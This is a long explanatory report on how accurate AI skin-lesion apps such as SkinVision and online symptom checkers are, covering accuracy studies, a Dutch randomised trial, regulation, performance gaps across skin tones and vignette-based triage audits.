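Doctors' warnings did not change this. In April 2022 a team overseen by Memorial Sloan Kettering published another paper on the apps in the *British Journal of Dermatology*, and the hospital titled its own account *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer*. Four years later, Alam and colleagues included photographs of the hospital's patients in their test.

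### What the 2020 review had to work with

A systematic review by Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, published in the *BMJ* in 2020, found little evidence for the previous decade's apps, with only nine studies covering six identifiable ones. One app, SkinScan, had a single study of 15 lesions, according to DocWire News' *AI-Based Smartphone Apps to Assess Moles Are Missing Skin Cancer Diagnoses*. The app missed all five melanomas and cleared the other ten lesions. With only five melanomas, the same exact calculation as above allows a true sensitivity of up to 52%, but the study gave no reason to trust the app.

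SkinVision had the best results, with 80% sensitivity and 78% specificity. These figures came from two studies of 252 lesions in total, 61 of which were malignant or premalignant. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 67% to 87% for specificity and 63% to 92% for sensitivity, so the app might miss anywhere from one in 12 cancers or precancers to more than one in three. Its accuracy was poor in three other studies, which compared its ratings with experts' recommendations instead of with biopsies.

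Up to 45% of the images in the reviewed studies could not be evaluated, and most of the studies excluded such images, which made the figures even harder to interpret. Suppose an app has a sensitivity of 80% but fails on 45% of photographs, and fails equally often on cancers and harmless lesions. Of every 100 cancers that people photographed, it would flag only 44, wrongly reassure the user about 11, and give no answer for 45. A failed photograph isn't a success, but it is less harmful than false reassurance because the user may try again or see a doctor.

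Users took none of the photographs, so the studies did not test how people at home choose a mole and photograph it.

Other evidence suggests that even moving from a standard image collection to a clinic can reduce accuracy. *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence*, a review of melanoma tools for general practice, found three studies of mobile apps. In one, an app on the market classified a public set of challenge images with a sensitivity of 80.0% and a specificity of 95.0%. On the same images, 157 dermatologists had averaged a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 64.4%. The other two studies tested apps on patients in clinics and reported lower figures, and the review concludes that results on challenge images may not carry over to real settings. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because there were only three studies and they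 tested different apps. The review is still fairly positive about apps, and suggests they could help people in remote areas who cannot easily reach a specialist.

### SkinVision after the review

After SkinVision replaced its older software with a neural network, studies reported higher sensitivity. The highest figure came from Andreea Udrea and colleagues in 2020. HealthExec's *Skin cancer may be diagnosable by algorithmic smartphone app* reports that they trained the network on 131,873 images from 31,449 users, which dermatologists had rated for risk, and tested it on 285 laboratory-confirmed cancers and precancers. It flagged 95.1% of them (93% of the melanomas and 97% of the carcinomas and their precursors). On a separate set of 6,000 lesions that clinicians had judged benign, its specificity was 78.3%.

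This was only partly a test on outside data. Some of the 285 cases came from two earlier clinical studies, but others came from the app's user database, which had also supplied the training images. The benign lesions came from that database too. The researchers assembled the sick and healthy groups separately, and the simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues showed how such a design can make a test look better than it is. A benign lesion that a clinician can confidently classify without a biopsy is probably easy for software too. SkinVision employees were among the authors.

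Sangers and colleagues avoided several of these problems by recruiting patients prospectively at more than one hospital and taking new photographs for the study. Across 785 lesions, the app had a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 70.4%. Sensitivity was higher on an iPhone (91.0%) than on an Android phone (83.0%). Older tests could not have shown that difference, because the researchers uploaded the same picture each time instead of taking photographs with different phones. SkinVision had given the researchers' department a grant. The median patient was about 70 years old, whereas people who download the app tend to be younger.

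In the Swiss hospital study by Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, accuracy was lower again by most measures. *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* reports that SkinVision rated 27 times as many lesions high risk as the dermatologists did. The review also reports that the app's area under the curve was between 0.62 and 0.72, depending on the reference standard. This is a measure of how often the app scores a randomly chosen suspicious lesion above a randomly chosen harmless one. A coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Because the measure covers all possible cut-offs, changing the score at which the app raises an alarm would not have solved the problem.

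| Test of SkinVision | Lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two studies pooled by Freeman and colleagues | 252 from clinics | 80% | 78% |
| Udrea and colleagues | 285 cancers and precancers from studies and users; 6,000 benign from users | 95% | 78% |
| Jahn and colleagues, against biopsies | 61 pigmented lesions that doctors biopsied | 83% | 60% |
| Jahn and colleagues, against dermatologists and imaging systems | 1,204 pigmented lesions | 41% | 83% |
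| Sangers and colleagues | 418 suspicious and 367 control lesions | 87% | 70% |

The rows differ in software version, target disease, reference standard and case mix, so they do not form a trend. Someone quoting a single number from them could truthfully choose 95%, as a company might in its advertising, or 41%, as a critic might.

A more recent independent study, from the university hospital in Ghent, found a sensitivity of 83%. SkinVision's *Response to media coverage about the study by UZ Gent* calls this a solid result, in line with "earlier independent research" that included studies from Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. SkinVision has supported research at Erasmus MC, so "independent" is a generous description. The company also points out that the data date from 2021 to 2023. The result may therefore not apply to the current version, but any improvement since then would have to be tested separately.

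Sensitivity was 95% in a study with company authors, 87% in one with company funding, and 83% in the independent study. Funding could explain the differences, but so could case mix, because the studies with less company involvement also relied less on cases from the company's own database. The available figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

### Cancers found and appointments made

Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues used the Dutch insurance programme to examine whether offering an app to the public leads to more cancer diagnoses, which accuracy studies cannot show. They compared the insurance claims of 18,960 people who had used SkinVision with those of 56,880 similar clients who had not. In the year studied, 6.0% of the users had a claim for a skin cancer or precancer, compared with 4.6% of the others. The difference was much larger for benign moles and other benign growths,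 for which 5.9% of the users and 1.7% of the others had a claim.

The app's users had about 14 more claims per 1,000 people for cancer or precancer and 42 more for benign lesions. The researchers estimated the cost per additional cancer or precancer detected at €2,567. Drug Topics' *Skin Cancers Successfully Detected With Digital AI App* notes that the cancer and precancer category ranges from melanoma to actinic keratosis, a common sun-damage lesion that seldom becomes dangerous. Some of the additional diagnoses may therefore be overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have harmed the person.

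Users' existing worries may explain part of both differences. According to MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*, Marlies Wakkee of Erasmus MC, who worked on the study, said some of the app's users are simply very worried about their skin.

Her team therefore ran a randomised trial, called SPOT, and presented its results in 2026. They invited about 226,000 adults insured with a Dutch non-profit company, and just over 19,000 agreed to take part. The researchers gave a randomly chosen three-fifths of them free access to SkinVision for 12 months and told the rest to see a general practitioner about any lesion that worried them. They compared everyone offered the app, including people who never opened it, with everyone not offered it. This preserves the benefit of randomisation but dilutes any effect of using the app.

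| Share of participants within 12 months | Offered the app | Not offered it | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% | 0.68 |
| Any skin cancer | 2.66% | 2.27% | 0.10 |
| Premalignant lesions | 6.9% | 6.3% | 0.23 |
| Healthcare visits for benign lesions | 3.9% | 2.6% | below 0.001 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Access to the app led about 13 more people per 1,000 to seek care for a benign lesion, but the trial did not show that it increased cancer diagnoses.

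The rate of 13 per 1,000 is less than a third of the 42 per 1,000 in the insurer study. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the populations differed and the insurer study counted people who had used the app. Still, much of the higher rate probably reflects who chooses to download a skin app rather than the app's effect on them.

The finding on cancer is less certain than the finding on benign lesions. The percentages correspond to about 30 melanomas among people offered the app and 24 among the rest. A rough confidence interval for the difference runs from two fewer melanomas per 1,000 people with the app to one more, so the app could have raised melanoma diagnoses by a third without the trial detecting it. For skin cancer of any kind, the difference favoured the app by about four cases per 1,000 and might have been significant in a larger trial. The number of diagnoses also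 doesn't show how early melanomas were found. An app could help by getting people to a doctor while a melanoma is still thin, even if the total found in a year stayed the same.

Wakkee offered another explanation, that knowing the study was about skin lesions may have prompted people in the control group to have theirs checked. Among trial participants, 6.7% received a diagnosis of skin cancer or precancer, compared with 2.4% of people who had not responded to the invitation. This difference is consistent with her explanation, but also with a simpler one, that people with damaged or troublesome skin were keener to join.

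The trial directly tests the argument that an app should be compared with what people would otherwise do. For these participants, the alternative was a clear instruction to see a general practitioner, in a country where they could do so, and the app was not shown to improve on it. People who face a long wait for a doctor might gain more. SkinVision supported the trial, so bias in the company's favour is unlikely to explain the disappointing result. A second phase gave both groups the app for a further 12 months, followed by another 24 months of observation.

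The Dutch researchers now plan to study a narrower use of the app, in which it helps people who are already worried about a particular lesion decide whether to see their doctor. Cancer should be more common in that group, and a low-risk result could spare people an appointment if they act on it.

### A stronger model against dermatologists

Available apps may lag behind what the technology can do. In July 2026 a team led by Anriot published a test of PanDerm in *JAMA Dermatology*. PanDerm is a foundation model, a large network that developers train on a broad collection of images and can then adapt to particular tasks. The researchers compared it with physicians at sorting a realistic range of skin lesions into nine categories.

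Experts with more than ten years of experience chose the right category for 74.2% of lesions, compared with an average of 65.9% for all physicians. The image-only version of PanDerm did about as well as mid-career doctors and better than novices, according to Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026). LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, likewise concludes that the model outperformed less experienced clinicians but did not match the experts.

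On the simpler task of telling benign lesions from malignant ones, PanDerm came first, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Its specificity was 94%, and since balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, its sensitivity must have been about 70%, meaning it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions. The clinicians accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, which is sensible because a missed melanoma can kill, while a needless biopsy leaves a small scar. Balanced accuracy weights both error rates equally, so PanDerm could rank first with a trade-off that a doctor would not want.

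At that cut-off, PanDerm would have met Alam and colleagues' target for harmless lesions and failed their target for cancers. A lower cut-off would catch more cancers, but the published scores are not enough to work out how much specificity would fall. The two studies also used different lesions. Anriot and colleagues do show that a current model can compete with a practising doctor on the same cases, so the worst results among the consumer apps are hard to blame on the limits of the technology. They did not test the model on photographs supplied by members of the public.

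### How the apps reached the market

The first notable action against skin apps in the United States concerned their advertising. In February 2015 the Federal Trade Commission charged the sellers of MelApp and Mole Detective with claiming, without adequate evidence, that their apps could assess the risk of melanoma, even in its early stages. Both apps asked for a photograph of a mole and some details about it, then rated the risk as low, medium or high. MelApp's seller and some of those behind Mole Detective settled, and agreed not to claim that a product could detect melanoma unless they had reliable scientific evidence.

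Such a case comes after the public has already used the app, and it restricts what the seller may claim without determining how accurate the app is. Sellers can also describe an app as educational, but Wolf and colleagues warned in 2013 that such disclaimers do not remove the danger, since users may still mistake the app's rating for medical advice.

European rules applied before sale but required little of manufacturers. Skin apps could carry the CE mark as class 1 devices, a category for low-risk products that also includes plasters and reading glasses, according to Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis*. Manufacturers of most class 1 devices declare for themselves that their products meet the requirements. Freeman and colleagues concluded that this process did not adequately protect the public, because an app, unlike a plaster, can wrongly tell someone with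 melanoma to stay at home. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which began to apply in May 2021, puts software that informs a diagnosis in a higher class and requires an outside body to assess it, but it gave products already on sale years to comply.

A CE mark is weak evidence of accuracy, particularly an older one. SkinVision had the mark both when Jahn and colleagues compared its ratings with those of dermatologists and when Sangers and colleagues obtained much better figures.

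App-store surveys suggest that most developers publish little that a user or doctor could check. A 2024 survey in *JAMA Dermatology* examined 41 dermatology apps that used AI. None had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and only a few disclosed any input from clinicians. ReachMD's *Analysis of Dermatology Mobile Apps with AI Capability Reveals Weaknesses, Transparency Concerns* (2024) reports that even the apps that claimed to help with diagnosis lacked supporting evidence. The surveyors also criticised developers for saying little about their algorithms and what happened to users' photographs.

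In 2026 a task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology published a larger survey, of 420 dermatology apps in European app stores. About 12% used AI, and 38 were AI tools for skin cancer. Only 20% had a link to research in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, according to Dermatology Times. The research included 24 clinical trials, five randomised controlled trials and six studies of apps after their release. Information about CE marking was also often unclear. Without published research, buyers have only the seller's claims about an app's accuracy, though the app may still be accurate.

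The developers are a varied group. Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, searched both app stores for the most popular apps that diagnose skin lesions. Besides ChatGPT, they chose Rash ID, from Appsmiths LLC in Mississippi, a skin scanner from a company in Vilnius, and another from I Lov Guitars Inc. in Ontario. These apps appear in the same search results as one whose maker has spent years working with a university hospital.

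SkinVision is now seeking to enter the US market, where the FDA demands more evidence than the old European rules did. In March 2026, SkinVision (2026) announced that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, would conduct the pivotal trial the FDA requires. By then, Dutch insurers had been paying for the app for almost seven years.

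## Accuracy across skin tones

An app can have high overall accuracy even if it works badly on dark skin, because people with dark skin are usually a small share of those tested. Suppose a test includes 1,000 cancers, 950 on light skin and 50 on dark skin, and the app flags 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. It catches 880 cancers, so its developer can truthfully report a sensitivity of 88%. If an update then made the app better on light skin and worse on dark skin, its overall sensitivity could still rise.

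| Cancers flagged | Light skin (950) | Dark skin (50) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 855 (90%) | 25 (50%) | 880 (88.0%) |
| After the update | 874 (92%) | 15 (30%) | 889 (88.9%) |

The update raises overall sensitivity by almost a percentage point, and a developer who looked only at that figure would release it. But the app now misses 35 of the 50 cancers on dark skin, up from 25.

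Researchers have to score each group separately to notice the problem, and they often lack the information to do so. *Systematic review of deep learning image analyses for the diagnosis and monitoring* covered 64 studies of AI for skin diseases other than cancer, and only 12 reported participants' ethnicity or skin type. According to MobiHealthNews' *Dermatology data sets lack ethnicity, skin type information*, researchers also found 21 public image collections containing 106,950 images. Skin type was available for 2,236 images, and 11 of those showed skin of the two darkest types.

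### What the skin-tone scales measure

Most studies sort people by Fitzpatrick type, a six-point scale that describes how skin reacts to the sun. Type I skin always burns and does not tan, and type VI skin never burns. A doctor can assign the type by asking what happens after an hour outdoors without sunscreen. The answer is related to skin colour, but people who give the same answer can have quite different skin colours.

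Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, measured how much skin colour varies within a single Fitzpatrick type. They recruited 64 patients in New York, 10 to 12 of each type, and measured the skin colour of 47 with a colorimeter, a device held against the skin. Colours within a single type varied so much that the types overlapped heavily. The ten people of type IV included four who described themselves as White, two as Black, one as Asian and one as American Indian.

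Researchers who work from old photographs can't ask the people in them about sunburn, so they estimate skin type by eye, which adds a second source of error. Google's *SCIN* describes a public collection of photographs from US volunteers, who could report how easily they tan. Type VI, the darkest skin type, made up 6.57% of the collection by the volunteers' own reports but 0.57% by dermatologists' estimates (Dermatology Times, 2024). A study of type VI skin could therefore have eleven times as many cases if it used the volunteers' reports instead of the dermatologists' estimates.

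The Monk scale measures skin colour directly by having a rater pick the closest of ten shades. Two raters who saw the patients in person agreed well. Monk ratings also matched the colorimeter readings better than Fitzpatrick ratings did, although neighbouring Monk shades still overlapped. When a rater used photographs taken in white light, the ratings were on average 0.7 of a shade lighter than in person.

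The choice of skin-tone scale can affect whether a gap shows up. Weir and colleagues ran a prize-winning melanoma algorithm on 587 lesions that they took to be benign. Its risk scores varied more clearly with Monk shade than with Fitzpatrick type, and were higher on average for Monk shades 8 and 9. Only 38 of the images showed skin of those shades. If the pattern is real, the algorithm would raise more false alarms on very dark skin. The study included no melanomas, so it could not show whether the algorithm would also miss more of them.

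### Apps that people can download

Tests of consumer apps seldom give results by skin tone, and the ten-app audit had too few patients with dark skin to do so. Shah and Agarwal designed their test to compare results across skin tones. They took 102 biopsy-confirmed images from a Stanford collection, with 34 from each of three skin-type groups (I–II, III–IV and V–VI), including 17 cancers per group. They uploaded every image to three skin apps and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. They dropped another app because it returned error messages for most of the images.

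Together the four tools named the right condition for 25.0% of images in the lightest group, 22.1% in the middle group and 18.4% in the darkest. Their sensitivity for detecting cancer was 43%, 56% and 41% respectively. The tools therefore did badly on every skin tone, and any further drop in accuracy on dark skin was small by comparison. The study is too small to show whether there was such a drop. For example, ChatGPT flagged 9 of 17 cancers in both the lightest and the darkest group, and the exact 95% confidence interval for that result runs from 28% to 77%.

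People questioned how Google's DermAssist would handle different skin tones before the public could use it. Google announced the app in 2021, saying it could recognise 288 skin conditions from a user's photographs. It grew out of *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), which describes a network that ranks 26 conditions. Vice's *Google’s New Dermatology App Wasn’t Designed for People With Darker Skin* reported that the data for that work consisted of 64,837 images of 12,399 patients, and that skin types V and VI, the darkest on the Fitzpatrick scale, made up 3.5%.

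Google told Vice that it had since added data from thousands of donors and millions of other images, but did not break these down by skin type in its statement. It also shared slides showing that the system was 87.9% accurate for Black patients, the highest figure for any ethnic group. The study behind the slides included few patients with type V skin and none with type VI, the darkest type.

The later Google network that Rikhye and colleagues tested on Stanford patients had the same design, and its errors had no detectable association with skin type. This is better evidence, but still weak. Only 63 of the roughly 1,480 patients with a recorded skin type were type V or VI. With 63 cases, an accuracy of about 73% has a margin of error of 11 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate gap. The reference diagnoses also came from a panel of dermatologists who looked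 at the same photographs. If the panel and the network made the same mistakes on dark skin, the study would have counted the network's answers as correct.

### Three algorithms on biopsied lesions

The most influential evidence of a gap comes from algorithms that researchers ran themselves. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images, the collection that Shah and Agarwal later used. It has 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford biopsied between 2010 and 2020. The researchers tried to match each patient with dark skin (type V or VI) to one with light skin (type I or II), with the same diagnosis where possible and a similar age, sex and date of photograph. This gave 208 images of light skin, including 49 cancers, and 207 of dark skin, including 48 cancers.

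They tested ModelDerm, an algorithm available online, and two they trained themselves using published methods and data, DeepDerm and HAM10000. Each algorithm kept the cut-off that had worked best on its original data, as a commercial product would. Three dermatologists also judged every photograph, and their majority vote was taken as their answer. The last column gives the area under the curve, a measure of ranking on which guessing scores 0.5.

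| Types I–II, then types V–VI | Sensitivity | Specificity | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 41%, 12% | 75%, 89% | 0.64, 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 69%, 23% | 38%, 68% | 0.61, 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 2%, 6% | 99%, 99% | 0.72, 0.57 |
| Three dermatologists | 84%, 40% | 60%, 79% | 0.75, 0.62 |

ModelDerm and DeepDerm missed far more cancers on dark skin than on light skin, and the differences are much too large to be chance. But their specificity was higher on dark skin because they called more lesions benign, whether cancerous or not, so part of the lost sensitivity comes from a cut-off that suited light skin. A separate cut-off for dark skin would recover some of it but cause more false alarms. It could not recover all of it, because all three algorithms were also worse at ranking lesions on dark skin, where DeepDerm did no better than guessing.

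None of the algorithms did well on light skin either. Their areas under the curve fell from between 0.88 and 0.94 on their developers' data to between 0.56 and 0.67 on the whole Stanford collection. For a light-skinned user of such a tool, that drop would have mattered more than the difference between skin tones.

The researchers then retrained DeepDerm and HAM10000 on 60% of the Stanford images, used 20% to choose the best version and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. The gap disappeared. DeepDerm reached 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark, and HAM10000 reached 0.74 and 0.77. Both now ranked lesions on dark skin better than the three dermatologists had. Three training methods that were designed to equalise performance between groups, but added no images, had left DeepDerm's gap as wide as before.

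Retraining on a few hundred varied images can therefore help a great deal. It is uncertain whether the benefit would hold at other clinics, because the test images came from the same clinics as the new training images, and each test split had only about ten cancers on dark skin. Scores after retraining were still well below those originally claimed.

### Why accuracy might fall

The obvious explanation is that the algorithms were trained on too few images of dark skin. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, using Fitzpatrick 17k, a set of 16,577 images from two online atlases. Annotators had labelled 7,755 images as the lightest skin types (I–II) and 2,168 as the darkest (V–VI). The set had no images of type VI skin for 25 of its 114 conditions.

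When the researchers trained a network on types I and II only, it named the right condition in 15.9% of type III images, 14.2% of type IV, 10.1% of type V and 9.0% of type VI, compared with 0.9% for guessing. When they trained on types V and VI only, the order reversed, with 12.9% for type IV and 4.4% for type I. Networks therefore do best on skin similar to the skin they were trained on. But when the training images covered all types in their usual unequal numbers, accuracy on a random fifth of the images showed no consistent pattern, at 15.8% for type I, 28.9% for type V and 15.5% for type VI. A shortage of images can cause a gap, but a modest share of dark skin in the training set may be enough to prevent an obvious one.

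Aggarwal tested this explanation directly in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, a 2021 study that trained one model on images of lighter skin and another on an equal number of images of types IV and V. Each model had to distinguish melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, a common and less dangerous skin cancer. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology for Darker Skin*, a 2025 review, reports that the model for lighter skin was still more accurate. Each set had only 150 images, so the difference could easily be due to which images happened to be included.

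A second explanation is that the diseases differ between skin tones, as they did in the Stanford collection despite the matching. Of the 49 cancers on light skin, 7 were of uncommon kinds, compared with 32 of the 48 on dark skin. An algorithm trained without examples of a rare skin lymphoma would miss it on anyone, but in this test most such misses would lower the measured accuracy on dark skin.

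Daneshjou and colleagues tested whether rare diseases explained the gap by repeating the analysis on common diseases alone. ModelDerm's areas under the curve were then about equal, at 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark. The gap remained for HAM10000 (0.75 on light skin and 0.62 on dark) and DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55). DeepDerm flagged 71% of the common cancers on light skin but only 5 of the 16 (31%) on dark skin. ModelDerm's training data included Asian as well as white patients, while the other two were trained on mostly white patients, which fits the explanation that the gap comes from unrepresentative training data. Rare diseases therefore explain some of the original gap, but probably not all of it.

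Kunwor and colleagues used the same collection and concluded that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. Their result supports the second explanation, but their measure of the skin-tone gap needs careful interpretation. They used the difference between the best and worst results among three skin-tone groups, which can never be negative. With such small test groups, it will be above zero by chance even for a model that performs equally well on all three. The worst results were for the lightest group with their cancer-trained network and for the darkest group with a general vision model called DINOv3.

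The retraining experiment cannot separate these two explanations, because the new images added dark skin and rare diseases at the same time. Someone could separate them by retraining one copy of the network on Stanford's light-skin images and another on the same number of dark-skin images with the same diagnoses, then testing both on dark skin. If both copies did equally well, the diseases would have been the problem.

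A third possible explanation is unreliable labels. Many developers train on photographs that dermatologists labelled by eye, and dermatologists also make more mistakes on dark skin. On the common diseases in the Stanford collection, the three dermatologists recognised 93% of the cancers on light skin and 62% on dark skin. A network trained on such labels will learn to call some cancers benign. In *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students and found that accuracy was lower on skin of colour in 11, higher in three and no different in two. They rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, partly because only three studies looked at real patients.

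Dermatologists' labels cannot be the whole cause of the accuracy gap between skin tones, because the HAM10000 algorithm had a gap too, and biopsies had confirmed every cancer in its training data. The cleanest test of the labels' effect would be to train the same network twice on the same photographs, once with dermatologists' labels and once with biopsy results, and compare the gaps.

The last explanation is that automatic exposure and colour balance can hide detail in dark skin, where redness is also harder to capture. In the Stanford collection, the dermatologists rated the photographs of light and dark skin as similar in quality, so obviously poor photographs do not explain the gap. A subtler shift in colour might still make an algorithm less accurate without affecting a doctor's diagnosis. Researchers could test this by photographing each lesion at several exposures and checking whether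 the gap changes. Weir and colleagues have published images of the same lesions in four lighting modes, which would allow a first test, at least for false alarms.

### Newer models and general-purpose models

Most recent work still finds lower accuracy on darker skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, combined 18 studies and found a high average area under the curve of about 0.88. Accuracy tended to be higher for skin types I–III than for types IV–VI, and it fell substantially when the images came from smartphones or from clinics outside specialist centres.

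General-purpose models that read images show a similar pattern, though the tests are few and mostly concern GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In one test described in the 2025 review, Patel Housley and colleagues used 324 images of biopsy-confirmed lesions. GPT-4o's sensitivity and specificity for melanoma were both significantly lower on skin types III–VI than on lighter skin. This is more worrying than the pattern in the Stanford study, because changing the cut-off can't fix a model that both misses more melanomas and raises more false alarms. Shah and Agarwal cite another 2025 test, in which ChatGPT's accuracy was 81% overall and 20% lower for people with skin of colour. That test included ten melanomas but no ordinary moles, so it didn't measure how well ChatGPT tells the two apart, which is what worried users most need.

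These results concern photographs, so they don't conflict with the absence of a detectable race effect in ChatGPT Health's triage of written cases.

Models built for medicine also have this problem. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports each model's accuracy on the skin type where it did worst, which an average can hide. On ten common disease categories from Fitzpatrick 17k, this was 28.1% for MedGemma 1.5 and 9.8% for LLaVA-Med, both on type VI. SkinGPT-R1 did much better on this measure, and type VI was not its weakest group. However, the comparison comes from SkinGPT-R1's own developers and relies on atlas images with doubtful labels. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) notes that in a sample of 504 images checked by dermatologists, only 69% were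 clearly diagnostic of the labelled disease.

Claims to have fixed the gap also depend on what the developers measured. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) found that an earlier model, SkinGPT-4, was weaker on darker skin. After retraining, the best version had "demographic parity" scores of 0.83 for type I skin and 0.90 for type VI, which the paper presents as robust fairness. Demographic parity compares how often a model gives a certain answer in each group. These scores do not establish equal accuracy, because a model can give an answer equally often in every group and still be wrong more often in one.

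Taken together, the newer studies indicate that many image-reading models are probably still less accurate on dark skin. Some models in these studies had little or no gap on some tests, so the gap isn't inevitable. Nobody can yet reliably estimate its size in the products people use now.

### How few melanomas the tests contain

The main obstacle is a shortage of cases. Before the Stanford collection, no public benchmark had biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. That collection has 48 on skin types V and VI, but only 16 are common cancers, a category that covers melanoma and the two main carcinomas. It therefore has at most 16 melanomas on dark skin, and probably fewer.

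Even 16 cases would be too few to measure an app's sensitivity precisely. If the app caught 8 of them, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 25% to 75%. If it caught all 16, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 79%. Fitzpatrick 17k has more images, including roughly 208 of malignant lesions on skin types V and VI. About 50 of those would be melanomas if melanoma makes up the same share of cancers on these skin types as in the whole dataset, but nobody knows how many of the diagnoses were confirmed by biopsy.

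Comparing two groups takes even more cases. Suppose an app's sensitivity for melanoma is 80% on light skin and 60% on dark skin. A study would need about 80 melanomas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the sensitivity on dark skin were 70%, the study would need about 290 in each group. Studies that report no significant gap based on a handful of cancers could therefore have missed a gap that would matter greatly to patients.

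Melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin, so a single hospital may take decades to collect that many cases. Researchers would have to pool images from many hospitals, preferably including some in countries where most patients have dark skin. Ding and colleagues found no study of doctors' accuracy from any such country.

### Doctors with AI help

A tool that is equally accurate across skin tones may still give unequal results. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment in which 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries looked at photographs of skin disease. The 364 images covered 46 diseases, mainly rashes and other conditions that look inflamed, with roughly equal numbers of images for each skin type. Doctors gave up to three diagnoses, then saw an AI's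 suggestion, which they could add to their list, put first or ignore.

Without AI help, dermatologists included the right diagnosis among their three for 38% of images, and primary-care doctors did so for 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin (types V and VI) than on lighter skin. Primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin.

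The researchers chose an AI that was about equally accurate on all skin types. With its help, the share of correct first diagnoses on the eight main diseases rose from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care doctors. But the primary-care doctors gained less on dark skin, which widened their accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five points. The dermatologists' gap did not grow significantly.

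Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin, so they are less able to judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits. Someone using an app at home has less training than these doctors. If the explanation is right, an app that was equally accurate on every skin tone could still help some users less when they have to judge whether its answer matches what they see. Testing the app's accuracy only on uploaded photographs would not detect this difference.

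## Symptom checkers tested on written cases and on patients

Most tests of symptom checkers use written vignettes instead of patients. Someone on the research team enters each case as if they had the symptoms. In the first large test of this kind, in 2015, checkers gave suitable triage advice in 57% of cases, and the score was much the same when the test was repeated five years later. Other researchers have since found that the score depends partly on who enters the cases. In a few hospital studies, patients have entered their own symptoms.

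### The 2015 audit

Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, tested 23 free checkers on 45 vignettes. Most later studies have used the same method, which Kopka and Feufel (2026) describe in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*:

1. The researchers collected cases from textbooks and other medical sources. Two doctors separately rated how urgent each case was, then discussed any disagreements. The set had 15 emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lung, 15 cases that needed a doctor less urgently, such as a middle-ear infection, and 15 suited to self-care, such as a cold.
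2. One person typed the cases into the checkers and answered their questions from the text.
3. The researchers sorted each checker's advice into the same three levels of urgency.
4. They counted how often the advice matched the doctors' answer.

The checkers listed the right diagnosis first in 34% of tests and somewhere in their top 20 in 58%. Doctors given the same vignettes put the right diagnosis first in 72%, according to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a 2019 review. The checkers gave suitable triage advice for 80% of emergencies, 55% of less urgent cases and 33% of self-care cases. Most of their triage mistakes were therefore overcautious, advising people to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home.

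Scores for individual checkers ranged from 33% to 78%. One checker, iTriage, sent everyone to the emergency department, which would score 33% on these vignettes. It recognised every emergency, but its advice couldn't help anyone decide whether to go to hospital. The ranking of the better checkers is uncertain because each was tested on at most 15 emergencies. If a checker recognised 12 of 15, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from 52% to 96%.

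### Whether accuracy has risen

In 2020 Malte Schmieding and colleagues in Berlin put the same 45 vignettes through 22 checkers. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* reports that the median checker gave suitable triage advice in 55.8% of cases, compared with 59.1% in 2015. Triage had not improved overall, but the types of error had changed. Checkers that could recommend all three levels of urgency advised too little urgency in 43% of emergencies, up from 21% in 2015, and sent 3% of self-care cases to the emergency department, down from 18%.

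The change came largely from which products were on offer. Only eight of the 15 triage checkers from 2015 were still available, and five of those eight had improved their overall score. Hill's team in Australia tested 36 checkers in 2020 on a partly different set of cases and also found that they missed many emergencies, with the median checker recognising 61.5% of them.

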